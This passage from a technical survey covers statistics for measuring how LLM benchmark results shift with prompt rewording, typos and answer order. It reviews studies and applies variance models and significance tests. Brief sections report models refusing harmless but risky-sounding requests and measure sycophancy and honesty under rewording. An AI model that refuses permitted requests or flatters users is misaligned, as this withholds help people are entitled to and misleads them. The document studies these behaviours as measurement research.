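Here $\tau_h$ is the effect of temperature and $\lambda_m$ is the effect of the model. Each pair in brackets is an interaction, so $(\phi\lambda)_{vm}$ is large if different models react differently to a wording. Interactions of three or more factors are included in $\epsilon$, and $\rho$ is again the difference between repeat runs. This is called a mixed-effects model because it treats questions and wordings as random samples from all those the tester might have used, but temperatures and models as fixed choices.

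Standard software estimates a variance for each random term from a small pilot test. For a planned test with $N'$ questions, $V'$ wordings, $M$ models and $R'$ repeats at one temperature, the variance of the average score should then be

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_h)=\frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{M}+\frac{1}{N'}\Big(\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_{\alpha\tau}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{M}\Big)+\frac{1}{V'}\Big(\sigma_\phi^2+\sigma_{\phi\tau}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\phi\lambda}^2}{M}\Big)+\frac{1}{N'V'}\Big(\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2+\frac{\bar\sigma_\epsilon^2}{M}+\frac{\bar\sigma_\rho^2}{MR'}\Big)$$

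The bars mark averages over the models. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

The tester can reduce the error from each source of variation only by adding more samples of that source. Suppose a pilot with one model at one temperature gave variances of 0.10 for questions, 0.0004 for wordings, 0.04 for question-by-wording and 0.03 for repeat runs. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across wordings is then 2 percentage points.

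| Plan | Runs | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 wording, 1 run each | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 wording, 4 runs each | 4,000 | 2.3 points |
| 4,000 questions, 1 wording, 1 run each | 4,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 questions, 4 wordings, 1 run each | 4,000 | 1.5 points |

The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. In the top row it would be 1.3 points, about 45% too small, because we can't estimate from one wording's scores how much another wording would have moved the average. With 4,000 questions it would fall to 0.65 points, but the real error would still be 2.1 points.

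In Messing's tests of safety ratings and political labelling, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times the ordinary estimate. With 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time. The true value here is the average over all the judges and prompts in the experiment. The corrected interval also allows for judges and temperatures outside the test, and Messing notes that this makes it too wide for anyone interested only in a fixed set of judges.

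Most of the hidden error in the safety test came from the choice of judge. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four chat models, using several wordings of the instructions. The judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The general effect of wording was under 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. This means that individual judges' scores changed with the wording, but no wording made all the judges stricter. A test with only one judge could not have separated that interaction from a general effect of wording.

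Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but would require nine times as many evaluations. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would require 120 times as many and reduce the error by only another 5%.

On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, all the wording terms together made up 2.7% of the variance. Running each question three times with the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget to add questions first and then wordings. A pilot still needs repeated runs to measure noise, but after that, extra runs usually improve the accuracy of an average more if they use new questions and wordings.

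### Why the reported shares differ so much

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute over half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, far more than Messing's 2.7%. But Messing's figure is a share of the error in an average score, while theirs is a share of the variation in single answers.

In the pilot example above, differences in overall accuracy between wordings make up 0.2% of the variance of single answers but 70% of the error of an average over 1,000 questions asked with one wording. The question-by-wording part makes up 23% of the variance of single answers but only 7% of the error of the average, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel.

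The different totals explain only part of the gap. Suppose half of the variance in single MMLU answers came from the questions and half from question-by-wording effects. Messing's breakdown is for 200 questions and four wordings, so the question variance is divided by 200 and the question-by-wording variance by 800. Wording would still contribute 20% of the two combined. The figure would be lower if the flips differed from model to model, because Messing's equation puts such flips in $\epsilon$ and doesn't count them as wording.

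The kind of edit probably explains much of the remaining difference. Messing's four wordings kept the same task and answer format, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Romanou and colleagues also added typos, ran words together and padded prompts with quotation marks. They ran each prompt once, so their figure includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the edits when answers are random.

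Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer, and counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the prompt was reasonable, since it didn't ask for the same output as the others, but the difference shows that this share depends on the set of prompts as much as on the model.

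### Testing whether a difference is real

When two wordings cover the same questions, McNemar's test checks whether their accuracies differ. It uses only the questions on which the results differ. If $b$ questions are right only under wording 1 and $c$ only under wording 2, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If neither wording is better, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With $b=24$ and $c=10$, the statistic is 5.76, and the chance of a gap at least this large under the same assumption (the p-value) is about 0.02. For small counts, an exact calculation based on fair coin tosses is safer.

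Cochran's Q extends the test to $k$ wordings:

$$Q=\frac{(k-1)\big(k\sum_j C_j^2-T^2\big)}{kT-\sum_i R_i^2}$$

where $C_j$ is the number of correct answers under wording $j$, $R_i$ is the number of wordings under which question $i$ is right, and $T$ is the total number of correct answers. In the five-question table, $Q=3\cdot(4\cdot75-17^2)/(4\cdot17-61)=4.7$. With four wordings it would have to exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a fall in accuracy from 1.0 to 0.6 could be chance. Five questions are also too few for the usual cut-off to be reliable.

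Like the spread of accuracy, both tests miss flips that cancel out. With $b=c=17$, McNemar's statistic is zero even though 34 results changed. To find out whether those changes exceed random variation, testers need repeat runs and a different test. They can repeatedly shuffle the wording labels among each question's runs and recalculate the excess disagreement. If wording has no effect, the labels are interchangeable, so the observed excess should be typical of the shuffled values.

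Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two wordings than for estimating an average. Comparing the wordings on the same questions cancels out differences in question difficulty, so noise between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. The same happens when two models are compared on the same questions. In such comparisons, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that noise from the models' answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions.

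Which wording scores best can still depend on the choice of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts on random subsets of benchmarks, using greedy decoding. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt scored best on each of five subsets of 200 MMLU questions. The prompts were not all equivalent, since some added guidance on how to reason, but a similar result would be unsurprising for true paraphrases. If a model is right under only one of two wordings on 15% of 200 questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

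### Resampling by question

The bootstrap can put a confidence interval around any of these measures. A program draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the test contains, then recalculates the measure. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The program has to draw whole questions, with all their wordings and runs, because answers to the same question resemble each other. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) proposes this "clustered" version for estimating accuracy on altered questions. Suppose a test has 200 questions in ten wordings each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.6. The 2,000 answers then give only as much information about average accuracy as $2{,}000/(1+9\cdot0.6)\approx313$ independent answers would. Drawing answers one by one would make the standard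 error about 2.5 times too small.

Resampling questions assumes that they represent a larger population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues address this assumption in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. They distinguish performance on the exact questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from performance on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). According to *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy involves more uncertainty. The same distinction applies to wordings. A bootstrap over questions alone describes the wordings in the test, and a claim about other wordings has to include the variance between wordings, as in Messing's formula.

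Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which adapt the mixed-effects model to right-or-wrong scores by adding up effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. These often give narrower intervals than simpler methods but require more assumptions. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one using small data tables and the other formal arguments. Their results on any single question were more consistent for the table task but varied more between questions, and average accuracy would not have revealed either difference.

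An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a test would find 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. The estimated effect of rewording was smaller than this minimum in 36 of 87 combinations of judge and task, and they call those results uninformative rather than evidence of stability.

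### Choosing a baseline and correcting for many tests

Repeat runs of the same prompt are the right baseline for testing whether rewording changes a model's answers. Testing whether one particular detail matters requires a stricter baseline, because changing the detail also changes the wording. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a single sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, using as a baseline paraphrases that altered about as much text as the study's edits. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. With the same method, they found a clear gender bias in guesses about people's occupations, so the method can detect real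 effects.

Comparing every pair among ten wordings takes 45 tests, and some can be significant by chance. Even 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm if wording has no effect. Two common corrections both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,k/m$ and treats every p-value up to the largest one that meets its threshold as significant. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

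| p-value | Holm threshold | Passes Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | 0.025 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No | 0.0375 | Yes |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues use Holm's method for their four main results, one per task, and Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate for exploring individual judges. They also treat judges from the same developer as related, since such models share training data and methods. This made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, so the loss from rewording was clearly above their 2-point threshold on two of the four tasks instead of all four.

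Random variation can also mislead a search for the feature of a wording that causes a change. Subasic and colleagues checked whether features such as length, choice of verb or the role assigned to the judge explained why some instructions led judge models to agree more. Each feature seemed to explain between 26% and 48% of the differences, but there were only five paraphrases of each instruction, and sorting them into groups at random explained just as much.

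## Testing reworded questions and requests

Paraphrasing a question usually changes a recent model's average accuracy by only a point or two, while typos and broken spacing lower it by several points. However, many individual answers change even when the average barely moves. Tests of opinions and refusals are smaller and harder to interpret.

### Accuracy on edited benchmark questions

The broadest recent test is Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues at Meta revised in October 2026. They edited the questions in existing benchmarks, aiming to keep the correct answers the same, and compared each model's accuracy before and after. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). The other two test writing code (HumanEval) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The commercial models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025,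 so the results can't show whether models released in the second half of 2026 do better.

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing stop-words (such as "of"), split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
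| Paraphrasing | New words, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all by GPT-4o |

Some of these edits are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo, and most people make far fewer typos than that.

An edit passes validation if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions, 100 for each combination of the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the four riskiest edits (typos, missing stop-words, split words and merged words), and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. In the five failures, the edit damaged words or symbols essential to the question's logic, such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. These checks show that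 a careful reader could still work out the answer. They don't show that the questions are as easy to read as before, and people might also make more mistakes if half the words were misspelled.

The models could reason freely on the multiple-choice questions, then had to put a letter inside an answer tag for a program to extract. This avoids the forced-choice problems that Hua and colleagues described, but a response without a readable tag would presumably count as wrong.

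The next table gives the loss from the worst edit in each group, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
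| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.0 |

The word-level group has six edits and each other group has only three, so the word-level column had more chances to include a bad result. But typos alone lowered every model's score more than any paraphrase did. The two Llama 3.1 models gained about 2 to 3 points from paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewrites may make questions easier by standardizing the language.

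GPT-5 seems much more sensitive to paraphrasing than Claude, but the evidence for this is weak. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored below Qwen3 8B even on the original questions, so results from this setting are probably a poor guide to GPT-5 at its best. It also lost similar amounts from very different edits (3.7 points from spaces around punctuation, 4.0 from a persona and 4.6 from a free rewrite), while Claude lost only 0.2 points from the spaces. GPT-5's losses may therefore share a cause that has little to do with paraphrasing. They also varied greatly between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrasing loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, compared with 0 to 1.5 for Claude.

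Some of the largest losses are probably formatting failures. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most from quotation marks, which reduced its accuracy from 33% to 11% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing would score roughly 20 to 25%, so many responses probably contained no readable answer. On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% because it copied the broken words into its code. One program had the right logic but could not run because it contained "numbe r" and "i nt". On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, but augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%.

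Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to sensitivity. It raised Claude's accuracy, but the model's average loss under three word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the effect, since two of the models were less than 2 points apart before the edits. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. With six models, two swaps between neighbours lower the correlation from 1 to 0.89. Line breaks around the prompt had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.63.

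Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in single answers to the edits for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. The edits' share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions were the larger source of variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. These shares are upper bounds because each prompt ran only once, and they combine the effects of all the edits, including paraphrases, typos and quotation marks.

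### Many flips, steady accuracy

Claude's loss of 0.38 points does not mean that paraphrasing changed only 0.38% of its answers, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025) measured how often models change their answers when questions are reworded. In it, 34 models answered about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. The options and their order stayed the same, and a model's most probable first token counted as its answer. On average, a model changed its answer between wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Yet the models' average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and fifth paraphrases.

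A language model's accuracy can stay nearly constant across wordings even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right under each wording. Across six wordings, it will get about 97% of those 200 questions right at least once and wrong at least once. But its accuracy will stay close to 80% under every wording, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy changes noticeably only when a wording makes many questions easier or harder at once, as heavy typos do by making them all harder to read.

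The flip rate for models that can do the task may be higher than 15% to 30%. On every benchmark, the six weakest models had accuracies within one percentage point of each other and close to chance. They probably chose the same option number every time. If so, they never flipped, and the average flip rate for the other 28 models was about 18% to 36%. This would also help explain why accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters. Among the larger models, the correlation was strongly positive (0.79).

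However, faulty paraphrases and first-token scoring may have inflated the rate. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases must be good because models gave more distinct answers as more were added. But the number of distinct answers to a question can never fall as wordings are added, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too. With so many questions, the quality of the paraphrases is a much bigger concern than chance in which questions were selected.

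Most models also did better on the original wording. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored higher on it than on random mixtures of the six wordings. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training, which would explain part of the gap. Their evidence is weak, since the link with the benchmark's age was not statistically significant. Paraphrasing hardly affected the ranking of models, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) above 0.9 on every benchmark. The 34 models differed far more in ability than the six in Brittlebench, so their ranking was less likely to change.

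### Opinion questions

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education. Each question had an original wording and five paraphrases. The system prompt told the models to answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", and the temperature was zero. (Studies that put value questions to both base and tuned models belong with the other base-model comparisons.)

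The average majority share across the paraphrases was about 90% to 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Even with an average of 90%, many questions can have inconsistent answers. Half of all questions would be inconsistent if each inconsistent question had one different answer out of five, and a quarter would be if each split three to two.

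With 200 questions, these averages have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. They show that the best models are fairly consistent on this set, but the margin is too large to rank the top three. Results from five models also can't support Alhetelah and Ahmad's suggestion that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, because the models differ in many ways at once and only Llama's size is public.

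Correcting for chance widens the gap between the models. Kappa between the original and paraphrased answers was 0.64 to 0.67 for the top three models, but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the lower values as greater sensitivity to wording. But kappa also falls when a model gives the same answer to nearly every prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B may both have done this, since they agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts. Their uncorrected scores were also lower, which suggests that part of the gap does reflect sensitivity to wording.

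Some of the paraphrases also ask something slightly different. One original question was "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" A paraphrase asked whether it would "be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden". Someone could answer no to the first question and yes to the second because they consider free university fair but too expensive, or because they think loans with easy terms remove the burden. One author reviewed all the paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them, but no second reviewer checked for cases like this.

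### Refusals of harmless requests

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether rewording a request changes whether a model refuses it. They took 2,000 prompts from collections of harmless but risky-sounding requests and generated five variants of each. Some variants changed the tone, and others replaced a keyword with a milder or harsher one. Nine models answered the prompts at temperature zero, under a fixed safety instruction.

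| Model | Prompts refused | "Confusion rate" among refused prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

To calculate the confusion rate, a program finds the five accepted prompts most similar to each refused one. It then scores how differently a model represents and predicts the words in the refused and accepted prompts, and counts the refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75. The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the dataset and may not be rewordings of the refused request, so the confusion rate is not a flip rate. Mistral 7B's rate of 40.9% does not mean that it accepted another version of 40.9% of the requests it refused.

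A simpler measure would be the share of requests that received both an answer and a refusal, but the refusal rates alone leave that share very uncertain. The OpenAI model o3 refused 874 prompts. If it refused whole sets of six, almost no requests would have received both responses. If every refusal came from a different set, 874 of the 2,000 requests (44%) would have.

The method also does not reliably distinguish rewordings that preserve a request's meaning from those that change it. Variants needed a similarity score of only 0.60 to pass, and a harsher keyword can change a request's apparent intent. The method counted any response containing words like "sorry" or "can't" as a refusal, though these words also occur in helpful answers.

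Even a dataset of over 10,000 prompts can be too small for some comparisons. Among variants that were close in meaning to the original but used different words, Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of the riskier-sounding ones (about 18 of 183) and 6.4% of the safer-sounding ones (about 11 of 171). With so few refusals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Rewording could also change the results of safety tests. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team tested this on 14 models of widely varying ability. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, including changes in formatting, tone and framing. LLM judges scored the responses for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. It ran each base prompt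 20 times and each variation four times.

The results were mostly noisy. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score changed more when the wording changed than when the same prompt was run again, but this was less clear on the other two tests. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to wording, and changes of tone or framing did not consistently matter more than typos. Posing the question as a hypothetical raised sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though a few Llama models account for much of that pattern. A hypothetical question may justify a different answer, so it isn't clearly an equivalent prompt.

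On the honesty test, each variation produced eight yes-or-no verdicts per model (two prompts, four runs each), compared with 40 for the base prompts. If a model is honest about half the time, a variation would have to change that rate by about 46 percentage points, almost to 0% or 100%, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The lack of a clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. More runs would reduce the noise, but two base prompts would still be too few to measure honesty in general. With 26 variations on three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

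### A mathematical explanation of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation in terms of a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt at each layer of the network. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at the same layer, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the model goes on to produce token $y$. If the two states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in log probability:

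$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)$, describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the product can't exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. To within the accuracy of the approximation, this means that

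$$\big|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big|\le\big\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

If the right-hand side were close to zero, both prompts would have to give $y$ nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient and the distance between equivalent prompts, in 11 small models using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and their product increased. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart and so have to learn each one separately.

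They also tested the idea by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the network and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 (a factor of about 12 in probability) to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 (a factor of about 2) when they did it three quarters of the way through.

The argument shows that hidden states allow prompt sensitivity, but not why it occurs. The upper bound can be high even when the outputs differ little. For example, if the gradient is $(3,0)$ and the states differ by $(0,4)$, the bound is 12, but the predicted change is zero because the states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The intervention adds little evidence about the cause, since copying one prompt's state into the other's calculation should make the outputs more alike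 whatever caused the original difference.

The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they did not scale the language models' states in the same way, so some of the growth could come from longer vectors. To show that equivalent prompts don't cluster, they would also need to compare the distances between those prompts with the distances between prompts that mean different things.

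The bound rises with PromptSensiScore within each model family, as the theory predicts. But each family has only two or three models, and the Llama family has two, so a straight line would fit its results perfectly whatever they were.

Much of the measured sensitivity may also come from the templates. Some end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others give only the question and options, so the probability that the next token is a letter should differ between them, as it does in forced-choice scoring. This may be why the template explained more of the variation in the model's output than the question did.

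One prediction does match Brittlebench, which found greater losses from typos in larger, preference-trained models. When Liu and Chu edited only one to three words, typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, and then paraphrases. They explain that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. These results can't show what preference training contributes, however, because the GPT-2 and Pythia models are base models, and none of the other models they tested has "instruct" or "chat" in its name.

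Rewording a prompt often changes a model's internal processing even when its answer stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) breaks a model's output down into interactions, effects that appear only when particular parts of the prompt occur together. Between 60% and 80% of the important interactions were unstable across prompt variations even when the final output did not change. A large internal change is therefore not enough to predict that the answer will change.

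## Testing answer order and prompt format

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question normally doesn't change its meaning, so testers can make equivalent prompts by shuffling them. This avoids the faulty paraphrases that complicate tests of rewording. In 2023, option order had large effects on the leading models' answers. Some recent models change their answers about as often when testers repeat an identical prompt as when they shuffle the options.

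### Rotating the options

Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten options have more than 3.6 million. A cheaper design uses only rotations, in which each option moves down one place and the last moves to the top. With $K$ options there are $K$ rotations, and every option appears once in every position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, write the position of option $j$ in rotation $s$, counting from zero, as

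$$\pi_s(j)=(j+s)\bmod K$$

For example, Phi-3-mini, a small tuned model from Microsoft, answered the question "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" in all four rotations under forced choice.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
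| 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

The model picks the same letter each time, but that letter stands for a different answer when the order changes, so this question counts as a flip. Testers have to convert each letter back to the answer it stands for before they compare responses. A test that used only the original order would have marked the model correct.

In rotations 1 to 3, "heat" had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had the rest. "Electrical" was therefore more likely than "heat" when it was at A but had almost no probability at B.

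A model that always chose "heat" would answer A, B, C and D once each. Questions that don't flip thus spread their answers evenly over the letters, and any unevenness comes from the questions that do. Ok and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{std}(f)=\mathrm{FL}\cdot\mathrm{std}(g)$$

Here $f$ is the share of all answers that fall on each letter, $\mathrm{FL}$ is the share of questions that flip, and $g$ is the share of answers on each letter among the questions that flip. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions, and on those it answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. A second model flips on only 10% of questions, and on those it answers A 85% of the time and each other letter 5%. The standard deviation of $f$ is 0.035 for both, although the first model flips four times as often. A score for uneven use of letters therefore can't replace a count of flips.

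Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so $\mathrm{FL}\le K(1-A)$, where $A$ is average accuracy. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. In *Maya a1* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B flipped on at most 2.4% of questions in three classification sets, but its accuracy was about 97% to 99%, so easy questions explain part of that stability.

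Rotations miss some flips because they use few orders and mostly keep the same neighbours together. Ok and colleagues ran eight models through all 24 answer orders. The average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations, but the models ranked almost identically either way. About one in ten questions that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four orders. Rotations are good enough for comparing models, but they can't show that the answer to a particular question stays the same in every order.

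### Telling a position from a letter

When options rotate, their positions and letters change together. Phi-3-mini may have preferred the letter A or the first place in the list. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two by moving letters and contents independently. Their design would give these four layouts of the radiator question:

| Layout | Options from top to bottom | Answer if the model always picks the first line | Answer if it always picks A |
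|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | heat | heat |
| Only the letters reversed | D heat, C light, B solar, A electrical | heat | electrical |
| Lines reversed, letters attached | D electrical, C solar, B light, A heat | electrical | heat |
| Contents reversed, letters in place | A electrical, B solar, C light, D heat | electrical | electrical |

Reversing only the letters reveals a preference for certain letters, while reversing whole lines reveals a preference for certain positions. Both layouts list the letters from D down to A, which may itself disrupt a model's answers, so it is fairest to compare them with each other.

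Llama 2's chat models gave unusually clear results on WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions. The figures measure how often the models chose an answer with different content from the one they chose in the original layout.

| Model | Only letters reversed | Lines reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

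The 7B model chose answers by position, and the two larger models chose mostly by letter. Their accuracy was 44% to 49%, about what a model would get by ignoring the contents. Stronger models at the time were more sensitive to position than to letter. On MMLU, PaLM 2 changed 16% of its answers when the letters moved and 26% when the lines moved. Across three commercial models and six benchmarks, position had the larger effect in 17 of 18 cases.

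Researchers still disagree about whether models' preference for certain answer letters or for certain positions matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a 2024 paper that attributed most of the bias to letters. The Llama 2 results suggest that the answer can differ even between sizes of the same model. If testers remove the letters, they must score the text of each option instead. According to *GYROval*, that lowers accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge.

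### The lowest and highest scores in the 2023 study

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT. For each question, they used the answer key to pick the worst and best order of options, and they report the resulting minimum and maximum accuracy. The minimum therefore corresponds to Faghih and colleagues' reliable capability, the share of questions the model gets right in every order tried, and the maximum corresponds to their maximum capability, the share it gets right in at least one order.

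| CommonsenseQA, one worked example in the prompt | Usual order | Minimum | Maximum | Right in some orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.2% | 79.1% | 94.3% | 15.2% |
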